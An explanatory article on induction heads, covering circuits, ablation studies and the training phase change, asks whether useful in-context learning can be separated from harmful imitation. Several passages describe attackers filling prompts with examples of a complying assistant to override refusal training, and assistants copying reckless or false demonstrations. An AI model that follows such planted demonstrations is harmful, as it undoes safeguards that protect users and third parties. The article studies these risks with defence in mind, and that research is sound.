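# Induction heads, in-context learning, and whether its useful and harmful forms can be separated

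## What in-context learning is and what separating it from harm could mean

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve its predictions by using what is in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, if a user types three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model answers in French without being told to translate. Researchers noticed this ability in GPT-2 and became much more interested in it with GPT-3, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The paper also argued for what was long the leading explanation, the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again.

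The same ability lets a model learn from bad examples. A prompt full of wrong answers can lead it to give another wrong answer, and a prompt in which an assistant goes along with dangerous requests can lead it to do the same. There is an argument that nobody can weaken this harmful form and keep the useful one, because the two are one ability. Judging that argument takes some knowledge of how the learning works inside a model and a decision about what would count as separating the two forms.

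### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ("National" with a space in front of it and "National" without one are different tokens.) Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and describes training as adjusting the model's weights to make a large body of text as probable as possible.

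Loss measures how bad a single prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over many predictions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of models often used in interpretability research, has 32. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have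 added.

A layer has two parts, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the current token divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the earlier ones, then carries a weighted mix of their information into the current token's stream. The head computes where to attend and what to carry over separately, using different weights for each. The MLP works on one position at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLPs often transform information already at a position or retrieve stored facts, such as the capital of Egypt.

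Anything a model picks up from an example earlier in the prompt must therefore pass through attention heads to affect later predictions, which is why so much of the research on in-context learning is about heads. A transformer without attention could use only the current token to predict the next one, so it could learn little more than which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

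After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it into the direct contributions of every head and every MLP. Indirect contributions, where one head feeds another, are harder to find.

### Two measures that share a name

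Researchers have measured in-context learning in two ways and have often used the same name for both. One is few-shot accuracy, where the prompt gives a few worked input-output examples of a task, called demonstrations, and ends with a new input. For example, if the prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model scores a point if it continues with "Cairo".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give an idea of how much demonstrations help. They took six simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, and kept only the questions that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly after ten demonstrations. With no demonstrations, the model got 5.5% of those questions right. With ten demonstrations with shuffled answers, it got 39.1% right. So even demonstrations with wrong answers can help, presumably because they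 still show what sort of word the answer should be.

The other measure is token-loss difference, the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. A larger number means that the model gains more from the extra context. An unusual surname in a novel is very hard to predict on its first appearance and fairly easy on its tenth. Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. Their texts were 512 tokens long, so the 500th token is near the end, and by the 50th the language and the type of document are usually clear. They subtracted the other way round, so in their charts a more negative score means more in-context learning. They preferred this measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it cannot isolate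 a particular behaviour.

They also expected few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference to go together on average, but later evidence casts doubt on this. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different groups of heads in twelve models. Disabling one group greatly reduced few-shot accuracy but had little effect on token-loss difference. Disabling induction heads tended to affect mainly token-loss difference.

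Repetition probably explains much of this. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly a third of all tokens in its training text completed a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the same stretch. A mechanism that repeats such pairs will lower the loss late in a document, but it will not produce "Cairo".

A second distinction is therefore whether a task's answer appears in the prompt. In an extractive task, the model has to find the answer in the prompt and copy it. Şahin and colleagues give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the answer is "pen", the first word of the second list. In an abstractive task, such as naming capitals, the model has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt.

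The prompt matters as well as the task. If the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", both words usually appear in the demonstrations, and a model can do quite well by copying one of them. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran their abstractive tasks a second time without any demonstration that shared its answer with the question. On three tasks with whole sentences as input, the score of an ordinary one-billion-parameter model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. The drop may overstate how much of the first score came from copying, since copying any label in the second prompt would give a wrong answer. Still, few-shot accuracy on a task with few possible answers is poor evidence of anything beyond copying.

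### What ablation can and cannot show

To find out which parts of a model do the learning, researchers mostly rely on ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what the model loses. The crudest way is to replace a head's output with zeros, but later layers never received zeros there during training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Yin and Steinhardt instead replaced each head's output with its average over their whole set of tasks, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt and leaves the rest looking normal. They also disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen heads for comparison, because disabling a fifth of a model's heads will hurt it whichever heads they are.

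Barez and colleagues distinguish three claims that such experiments can support. A component is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it impairs the behaviour, sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the component is disabled, and specific if disabling it affects only that behaviour.

Specificity is the relevant claim for separating harm from benefit. Suppose that disabling certain heads cuts the copying of false answers by 30 percentage points and also cuts accuracy after correct demonstrations by 10 points. Barez and colleagues would measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, which gives 30/40, or 0.75. The score depends on which other behaviours the researcher chose to test.

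A null result from an ablation is weak evidence that the removed head normally plays no part in a behaviour, because models often have several routes to the same behaviour and other components may take over. Positive results can also mislead, because a head may have more than one function. Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads with the highest induction scores also tend to score well above average on a quite different function, so removing them removes some of that function too.

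Ablating a finished model also doesn't show how it developed. A head might have been essential early in training but contribute little by the end. Researchers have to intervene during training to test this.

### What the ability is used for and what harm it carries

Teaching by example is the best-known use of in-context learning. Developers don't have to train a separate model for each task, because the same weights can translate, do arithmetic or answer questions, depending on the prompt. Following a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, also fits the definition, although much of that ability comes from training on instructions.

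Work with long documents also depends on in-context learning, though less visibly. A model that summarises a contract must keep to the names and defined terms on page one, and a model that extends a program should use the program's existing variable names and layout. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) add that developers have used in-context learning to build capable agents, which are systems that act over many steps, and that models can learn in context from feedback during a conversation as well as from demonstrations.

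The harms come from the same tendency to continue patterns in the prompt. In the mildest case, a model may copy errors, such as false labels in its demonstrations, even when they conflict with what it learned in training. Worse, an assistant may act recklessly because its earlier turns were reckless or because its prompt includes someone else's reckless transcript. Demonstrations can also override a model's training to refuse certain requests, and an attacker can try to exploit this by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies. Anwar and colleagues point out that longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) strengthen in-context learning and bring new risks. Olsson and colleagues had noted in 2022 that in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long context.

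Researchers don't yet know how much a prompt can change a model's behavior. Anwar and colleagues discuss a proof by Petrov and co-workers that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, given the right prompt. Safety training could not rule out a successful attack on such a model. But the proof relies on hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce such a model.

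### Four meanings of separation

Separation means reducing a model's imitation of harmful demonstrations while keeping the benefit of useful ones. Both need to be measured, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of the benefit. A model that ignored all demonstrations would imitate no harmful ones and would still do well on questions whose answers it already knew. A better measure is accuracy with demonstrations minus accuracy without them, on tasks where this difference is large before any intervention. The evaluation should also include a test on long documents, because few-shot accuracy can hold steady while the use of long context gets worse.

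Researchers could try to separate the two in at least four ways, and each calls for somewhat different evidence.

**Removing a component from a trained model.** Researchers could find the heads that copy false or harmful demonstrations and disable them. This would succeed if the model copied those demonstrations less but still gained as much from correct ones, and if disabling the same number of random heads did not have the same effect. Success would be the most informative result about the model's internals, because it would show that harmful imitation depends on parts that useful learning doesn't need. Failure would show less, because other components can easily take over the function of the disabled heads.

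**Withholding the training signal that builds it.** Developers can leave chosen tokens out of the loss, so that the model isn't trained to predict them. Şahin and colleagues did this for tokens that a model could predict by repeating an earlier pair. The right comparison is with an ordinary model trained on the same text, and with another that had equally many tokens left out at random. A program can easily spot a repeated pair of tokens, but harmful imitation has no such simple mark, so this method can reduce the harm only if the harm depends on a kind of copying that a program can detect. Showing that it works would also require a direct test on harmful demonstrations, which Şahin and colleagues were not studying.

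Developers can train a finished model to resist harmful demonstrations by training it further on prompts that contain bad examples, paired with good responses. To succeed, this must also reduce harm for kinds of bad example, prompt formats and numbers of demonstrations that were absent from the training. The risk is that the model learns to distrust demonstrations in general. Odd but harmless tasks, such as using a common word with a new meaning given in the prompt, would reveal this much better than familiar ones.

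**Controlling which text the model treats as an example to follow.** This approach does not change in-context learning itself. The same harmful transcript can appear in a prompt as a pattern to continue or as a document to summarise, and the aim is for the model not to imitate it when it is a document. A fair test uses identical text in both roles. Imitation should drop when the text is a document, the model should still answer questions about its content, and real demonstrations elsewhere in the prompt should work as well as before. This could work even if useful and harmful learning share a single mechanism. It does not protect against an attacker who can write where the examples go, and the boundary between examples and documents may be weak. Anwar and colleagues list the lack of robust privilege levels within a model's input among the unsolved security problems.

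## The induction circuit in a two-layer transformer

To weaken harmful imitation by changing a model's internals, researchers need to know how the model copies. The most complete account comes from models too small for practical use. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers of attention, typically with 12 heads per layer, and worked out from the weights what the heads did. Leaving out the MLPs makes this much easier because, once the attention patterns are fixed, each prediction is essentially a sum that can be examined term by term.

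The two-layer models contained induction circuits, in which a previous-token head in the first layer works together with an induction head in the second. These circuits form during training.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. An earlier position's score is the dot product of its key and the current position's query. The softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

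Elhage and colleagues split this process into two circuits. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends. The OV (output-value) circuit determines how attending to a given token changes the prediction.

In a one-layer model, each circuit is equivalent to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One entry in the QK table gives the attention score of an earlier "keep" when the current token is "in". One entry in the OV table gives how much attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind" as the next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which the weights store in compressed form.

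Researchers can study the OV circuits on their own by running a model once, recording where every head attends, and running it again with those attention patterns fixed. In principle, they could also change what a head copies without changing where it attends, which matters for anyone hoping to remove one kind of copying and keep another.

A one-layer model can already copy crudely. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be mainly copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise those tokens' probability. For example, "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. When the current token is "R", a copying head can attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

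This depends on which tokens the model learned to associate in training. It also causes odd mistakes, because one table links "keep" with "in" and a separate table links "keep" with "mind". A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

### The circuit step by step

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A, where each letter stands for a token. B followed A earlier, so induction predicts that B comes next.

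The previous-token head acts first. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. B's position, for example, now records both that its own token is B and that the token before it was A. The head writes the previous token's identity in different directions of the stream from those that hold the current token's identity, so later heads can read the two separately.

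The induction head, in the second layer, then acts at the final A, where its query depends on the current token. Its keys at the other positions depend on what the previous-token head wrote there, so each key represents the token before its position. The key at B represents A, which matches the query, so B's position gets a high score.

In the last step, the induction head copies B. Its value at B's position depends on B's identity, and the OV circuit turns that value into a higher score for B as the next token. B's identity therefore strongly affects what the head copies but, as Olsson and colleagues point out, has almost no effect on where it attends. This is why the circuit works for nearly any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

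Suppose B's position scores 5 and the other four positions, including the final A, score 0. B's position then gets e^5/(e^5 + 4), or about 0.97, of the attention, and each of the others gets less than 0.01.

If the copying strength is 6, full attention to a token would add 6 to that token's score. B's score is then about 5.84, and the scores of A, C and D are each below 0.1. If the vocabulary has only these four tokens and nothing else affects the prediction, a second softmax gives B a probability of about 0.99.

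Disabling the previous-token head would remove the record of which token came before each position, so all five positions would score 0 and each would get a fifth of the attention. B's probability would fall to about 0.16, and the model would favour A because A occurs twice. Ablating the previous-token head can therefore stop an intact induction head from working. It would also affect every other induction head that relies on the same previous-token head, whatever those heads copy.

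In a longer text, the match needs a higher score to get the same share of the attention. With 499 other positions at 0, a match with a score of 5 would get only 23% of the attention, and it would need a score of nearly 10 to get back to 97%. Other matches also reduce the attention a match gets. If A had appeared twice before, followed once by B and once by C, the head would divide its attention about equally between B and C.

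### Why one layer is not enough

The right prediction is B after the text A B C D A and D after C B A D A, because those are the tokens that followed the earlier A. In a one-layer model, a head's score for an earlier position can depend only on the token there, the current token, and their positions. In both texts, B is second, D is fourth, and the current token is A, so the head must give B the same score in both, and likewise D. It therefore can't favour B in the first text and D in the second.

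A second layer solves the problem because its keys can contain information that a first-layer head has moved. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. A later head can also use an earlier head's output in its queries (Q-composition) or in its values (V-composition). With V-composition, the second head passes on information that the first has moved, so the pair acts like a single head with a longer reach. Elhage and colleagues estimated that such pairs contributed little to their two-layer model's predictions.

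*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. Two layers with one head each are enough. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which researchers struggled to train one-layer transformers to do the task but succeeded with two layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers can also represent a version of the circuit that compares any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of one.

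The trained circuit isn't always the minimal one. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their main example drew on a single first-layer head, the previous-token head. After they later fixed a bug in the code behind one diagram, that head still appeared important, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Recognising an induction head

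Ordinary text is a poor test of whether a head does induction. At the second "Harry" in a passage, a head might attend to the earlier "Potter" because it came after the first "Harry", or because "Potter" often follows "Harry" in the training data. To rule out the second explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The supposed induction heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier copies.

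"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tested the induction heads' weights. If a head copies, its OV circuit should raise the score of whichever token it attends to. The part of its QK circuit that compares the current token with earlier tokens' predecessors should give high scores when the two are identical. Matrices with these properties tend to have positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that they map groups of tokens back to themselves rather than to their opposites. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues in both circuits.

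This was a fair test even though the researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, since strong composition alone would not make the eigenvalues positive. But positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix copies on average. It can still lower the scores of some tokens that the head attends to.

Checking weights is much harder in models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as one that passes two behavioural tests.

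The first is prefix matching. The researchers draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and repeat the sequence four times after a start-of-sequence token. At the seventh token of the second copy, for example, an induction head should attend to the eighth token of the first. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention the head gives to such targets. A head that spread its attention evenly would score at most a few hundredths.

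The second test measures copying. The researchers take the head's direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens and keep only the increases above the average effect. They then calculate the fraction of the total increase that goes to the token the head attended to, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. A head can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a previous-token head does badly on prefix matching regardless of what it copies, because it attends to the wrong token.

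Real heads fall along a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score is above 0.3, and as a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding position is above 0.5. It also notes that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean. A head that works purely in this way would repeat a false answer as readily as a true one, which makes it harder to separate useful copying from harmful copying.

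The two tests show what a head does but not how. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2, which stores each token's position in the residual stream. In this circuit, an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head shifts those positions forward by one and attends to the tokens there. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output goes into the induction head's query. The small models described above couldn't use this circuit because they don't keep position in the residual stream.

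Induction circuits differ between kinds of model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always writing the next one. A hidden token gives the head nothing to match, so first-layer heads supply a neighbouring token to the query as well as to the keys. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit in a small transformer with MLPs and found that the matching also ran through the first MLP. Researchers who want to disable induction in a large model therefore can't assume that the model uses the simple two-head circuit, even if some of its heads have high scores.

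### How much the simple account leaves out

Two sets of experiments measured how well the simple account describes small two-layer models. The first was a replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. Redwood replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's benefit remained. Restricting the previous-token head to the previous token preserved 99% of its benefit. Restricting the induction head to exact one-token matches and the first token of the text preserved about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

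So the first head did almost exactly what the simple account describes, but the second did something more complicated.

The other experiments used causal scrubbing, a method for testing a hypothesis about which parts of a computation matter. Researchers run a model on one text, but for inputs that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, they substitute activations (internal values) from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should be about as good as before.

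The researchers applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, including one clear previous-token head and two likely induction heads. They measured the loss only after tokens where repetition tends to be a good guide to what comes next. The normal loss was 0.160, and running the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The heads therefore reduced the loss by 0.053, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the percentage of that reduction that remained after the swaps.

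The simple account consists of three claims about the inputs to an induction head, which the researchers tested separately by swapping inputs. The swaps for the first claim, that the values depend only on the token at each position, preserved 90% of the difference. Those for the second, that the keys depend only on what the previous-token head copied from the position before, preserved 79%. Those for the third, that the queries depend only on the current token, preserved 51%. Making all three sets of swaps at once preserved 35%.

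Some of what was missing does little to weaken the account. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of the current token, wherever they are in the text. Every copy starts with the same vector, so these heads in effect write a second, altered version of the current token into the stream, and the induction heads use it. In the strict test, this second version came from an unrelated text and usually represented the wrong token. Part of the low score therefore reflects misleading information that the test introduced, so the score doesn't mean that two thirds of the heads' work was something other than induction.

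The other omissions were more substantial. Both the queries and the keys used information about the last three tokens, not just one. The supposed previous-token head also didn't always attend to the previous token. After "a" or "an", for example, it often attended two positions back, and it treated quotation marks differently.

When the researchers allowed for all of this, their hypothesis preserved 89% of the difference. It still recognisably described induction, but was much less tidy than the original. Another version preserved 91% by leaving several first-layer heads untouched, so it was less informative about what those heads do.

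These models were small, and Olsson and colleagues could not fully work out the more complex induction heads in large models with MLPs. They suspected that those heads match on more than the preceding token, and on features more abstract than exact tokens. Even in the small models, disabling only the pathways in the simple diagram would leave intact some of the routes by which an induction head gets its information.

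### Blending exact and partial matches

When a head matches on several tokens, an earlier passage may match only some of them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) found that an induction circuit can combine exact and partial matches in much the same way as the n-gram models that came before neural networks.

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens earlier. Longer contexts are more informative but rarer. With a vocabulary of five tokens there are 25 possible two-token contexts, so in a sequence of 64 tokens each occurs only two or three times on average. A model that relied on exact counts would often have very few examples to predict from, and it would give a probability of zero to any token it had not yet seen follow the context. The usual remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability to unseen outcomes,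 often by using shorter contexts.

In the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed, the first layer has one head for each token of context. One head copies the previous token, the next copies the token two back, and so on. A single second-layer head then compares the current context with the context before every earlier position. Each place in the context has a weight, β, and an earlier position's score is the sum of the weights for the places where the two contexts agree. The probability that the next token is m is

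P(m) = [e^κ/V + Σ e^(β_M) N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ e^(β_M) N_M]

Here M is a pattern of agreement, such as "only the more recent token matches", and the sums run over all possible patterns. β_M is the total weight of the matching places. N_M is the number of earlier positions with pattern M, and N_M(m) is the number of those where the token was m. V is the vocabulary size. The terms with κ come from a start-of-sequence token and disappear without one.

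Suppose the context is two tokens long, with a weight of 3 for the more recent token and 1 for the older one. There is no start-of-sequence token, and the text contains eight earlier positions to compare.

| Earlier contexts | Token that followed | Weight of each | Total weight | Probability | Probability with both weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matches both tokens | X | e^4 ≈ 54.6 | 54.6 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
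| Two match only the recent token | Y | e^3 ≈ 20.1 | 40.2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Five match neither token | Z | e^0 = 1 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The one full match outweighs the two partial matches combined, but the partial matches still have a large effect. Doubling the weights to 6 and 2 moves most of the probability to X. As the weights increase further, X's probability approaches 1, and the circuit simply counts exact matches. The earlier example with A and B used a one-token context with a weight of 5, but it also had a copying strength and a second softmax. Here, the shares of attention are the probabilities.

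Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, like other methods in classical models, resembles this circuit. It mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions, while the circuit's proportions depend on which matches the text contains. If the full match were missing from the example, Y's probability would rise to about 0.89 without a special rule for falling back on shorter contexts. The circuit also uses contexts that match on the older token but not on the recent one, which these classical methods ignore. With the weights above, such a match would count for e^1, or about 2.7.

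The start-of-sequence token provides another kind of smoothing. In the construction it represents every token in the vocabulary equally, so attending to it acts as if each token had occurred a few more times. Suppose only exact matches count and the start token adds one occurrence per token. With five tokens in the vocabulary and a single match followed by X, the probability of X is (1 + 1)/(1 + 5), or 0.33. After ten matches, all followed by X, it is 11/15, or 0.73. Without the start token it would be 1 in both cases.

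Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to the start token when they find no match, and took this to mean that the heads were doing nothing in those cases. In the newer construction, the heads also give the start token some attention when there is a match, which keeps the model from being too confident on little evidence.

D'Angelo and colleagues then checked whether training produces the same behaviour. They trained two-layer transformers on random sequences with five possible tokens, in which each token's probabilities depended on the previous two tokens. In one set of sequences, each two-token context had its own unrelated probabilities. The trained models spread their attention over partial matches when there was no start token, and relied on exact matches and the start token when there was one. Either way, they came close to the best possible predictions, while plain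 counting did badly on short sequences.

In another set, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were more informative. The trained models blended exact and partial matches even with a start token, and they did better than any fixed number of extra counts. A version of the hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers, the weights for the recent and the older token, did as well as the fully trained models. The weight for the recent token was larger, which fits the way the researchers generated the sequences, though they did not prove that it was the best choice. A standard transformer with an MLP showed the same pattern of attention.

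These results come from two-layer models on artificial sequences, and D'Angelo and colleagues left natural text and larger models to future work. However, the induction heads in the experiments on small language models also matched on more than one token. If heads in large models behave similarly, they can continue an earlier passage even when the prompt doesn't repeat it exactly, and changing a word or two of a harmful demonstration would weaken the copying without stopping it.

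## When induction heads appear during training

The weights of a small model show how an induction head works, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on it. Olsson and colleagues studied that question indirectly by following 34 transformers through training and recording what else changed when induction heads formed. They hypothesized that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In large models, they expected the heads to match and predict similar text, not just identical tokens.

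If the hypothesis is right, disabling the heads that copy harmful demonstrations will probably also disable much of what makes useful demonstrations work.

The 34 models included small transformers with and without MLPs, a series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few with an altered architecture. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only about 15 of each large one. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, each on a single head. They made six arguments from this evidence and acknowledged how much weaker the case was for large models.

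### The phase change

The argument from co-occurrence is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. Early in training, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 in every model. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (1 to 3 billion in the small models), it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. More than 75% of the final amount appeared in this short period, which Olsson and colleagues called the phase change. In the large models, it came perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training.

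Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same stretch of training, except in the one-layer model, which formed no induction heads and never gained much from context. The phase change was even visible in the overall loss, which briefly fell faster than it had just before. Most new abilities change the overall loss too little to notice, because it is an average over every kind of token.

The researchers also used the opening of the first Harry Potter book to see which predictions changed. After the phase change, the model was much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout the passage. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". An induction head would produce both changes.

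The strongest alternative explanation is a common cause. During the phase change, a model may be learning to combine attention heads across layers in general. Induction heads need this ability, but so would other mechanisms, any of which could contribute to the jump. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility. They also noted that with only 15 snapshots, the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence, and that the mechanism could change after the phase change even if the score stays constant. The score is measured relative to the loss at the 50th token, which keeps falling during training, so the same score probably becomes harder to achieve.

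The same coincidence appears in other models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that token-loss difference in the Pythia models rose most between 1 and 2 billion training tokens, just as induction heads emerged. In much smaller GPT-2-style models, the two-layer model began to outperform the one-layer model at 32 to 64 million tokens, also during the phase change.

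Few-shot accuracy less clearly follows the same course. According to *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), it improves gradually and predictably on complex tasks and appears to jump only on easier, pattern-based tasks. Those jumps may look sudden partly because the training snapshots are widely spaced. Token-loss difference, which mostly tracks copying, may therefore make the development of in-context learning as a whole look more sudden than it is.

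### Moving the phase change

Seeing induction heads and in-context learning rise together is weaker evidence of a causal link than changing one and checking whether the other changes too. One-layer models lack both induction heads and the jump in in-context learning, which hints at a link, but they differ from deeper models in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction easier.

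An induction head needs keys that represent the token before each position, and normally an earlier layer has to supply that information. In the altered "smeared key" models, each head could mix a position's key with the key of the position before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. In the sequence A B C D A, a head with s near 0 has a key at B's position that represents A. At the second A, the head can therefore attend to B without a previous-token head.

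One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models don't. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained the same way. This is also evidence against the idea that the training schedule causes the phase change. The small models' learning rate was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change, but the models with and without smeared keys shared that schedule.

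The results fitted the simpler prediction that the whole jump would move. If induction heads were only one of several major mechanisms, only part of it might have moved. However, smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, so they could also help other mechanisms that use that token. The experiment covered only one- and two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, which allows for other mechanisms in larger models.

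### Disabling heads in small models

The ablations were the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for nearly all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Oddly, disabling most of the other heads increased token-loss difference. The researchers reasoned that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or the context, so if an ablation damages the general knowledge, context can contribute more. A larger token-loss difference can therefore result from damage to the model's other abilities.

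In models with MLPs, the results are harder to interpret because the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that serves a different function, while an MLP that uses two heads may still work well enough with one. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite effect from the others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

They did no ablations on their full-scale models. Each ablation required running 10,000 examples, and larger models have more heads to test and take more compute to run. Other researchers have since disabled induction heads in larger models, and their results were less favourable to the hypothesis.

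### Heads that do more than copy

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random text, which does not test translation or classification. To show that the same heads might also perform such tasks, they described three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model.

One head mostly copied text word for word. When a prompt gave a sentence in English and then in French and German, another head attended to the earlier word whose translation was due next, even where the word order differed. The third worked on a made-up classification task. Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a digit that labelled which of the four types of pair it was. From the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same type. A head that ignored the type would give them about 25% if the four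 types were equally common.

All three heads scored high on prefix matching (0.75, 0.85 and 0.94). But the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, and it did not always raise the probability of the right word directly. The researchers guessed that later layers completed the computation.

These examples are hand-picked, and a head attending to a useful place does not show that the model's answer depends on that head. A different mechanism could produce most of the translation. Olsson and colleagues claimed only that the examples make a broader role plausible.

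The researchers' argument from mechanism has a similar limit, because it shows that induction heads must help with in-context learning but not how much. An induction head looks up the most similar earlier case and predicts the same outcome, and a longer text contains more cases to look up. In two-layer attention-only models, the researchers could attribute the large gain in in-context learning to induction heads by elimination. The only other serious candidate was the simple copying head, and one-layer models have copying heads but don't show the large gain. Elimination doesn't work for large models with MLPs, because nobody could list all the other candidates.

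### From small models to large ones

The last argument is the continuity between small and large models. Every model with more than one layer went through a phase change, formed induction heads and ended with about the same token-loss difference. If large models learned from context in some other way, one might expect a visible break somewhere between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, but there was no such break.

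The main objection is that larger models have more heads and can support mechanisms that small ones can't. If these also form during the phase change, they could account for most in-context learning in large models without any visible break.

Similar scores are also weak evidence that models learn from context in the same way. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model gain about the same amount between the 50th and the 500th token, although the larger model is far better at using a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the larger model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out.

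The researchers graded their evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For small models with MLPs, they rated it strong and causal for the first claim but only medium for the second. For large models, they rated it medium for both, and the evidence for the second claim was only correlational. They also considered the case stronger at the time of the phase change than at the end of training, since much can change inside a model while its score stays the same.

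### What has to form first

Comparing snapshots shows when induction heads form but not what delays them. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training. Their method, clamping, fixes part of a network's computation at the correct values from the first training step, so the network only has to learn the rest.

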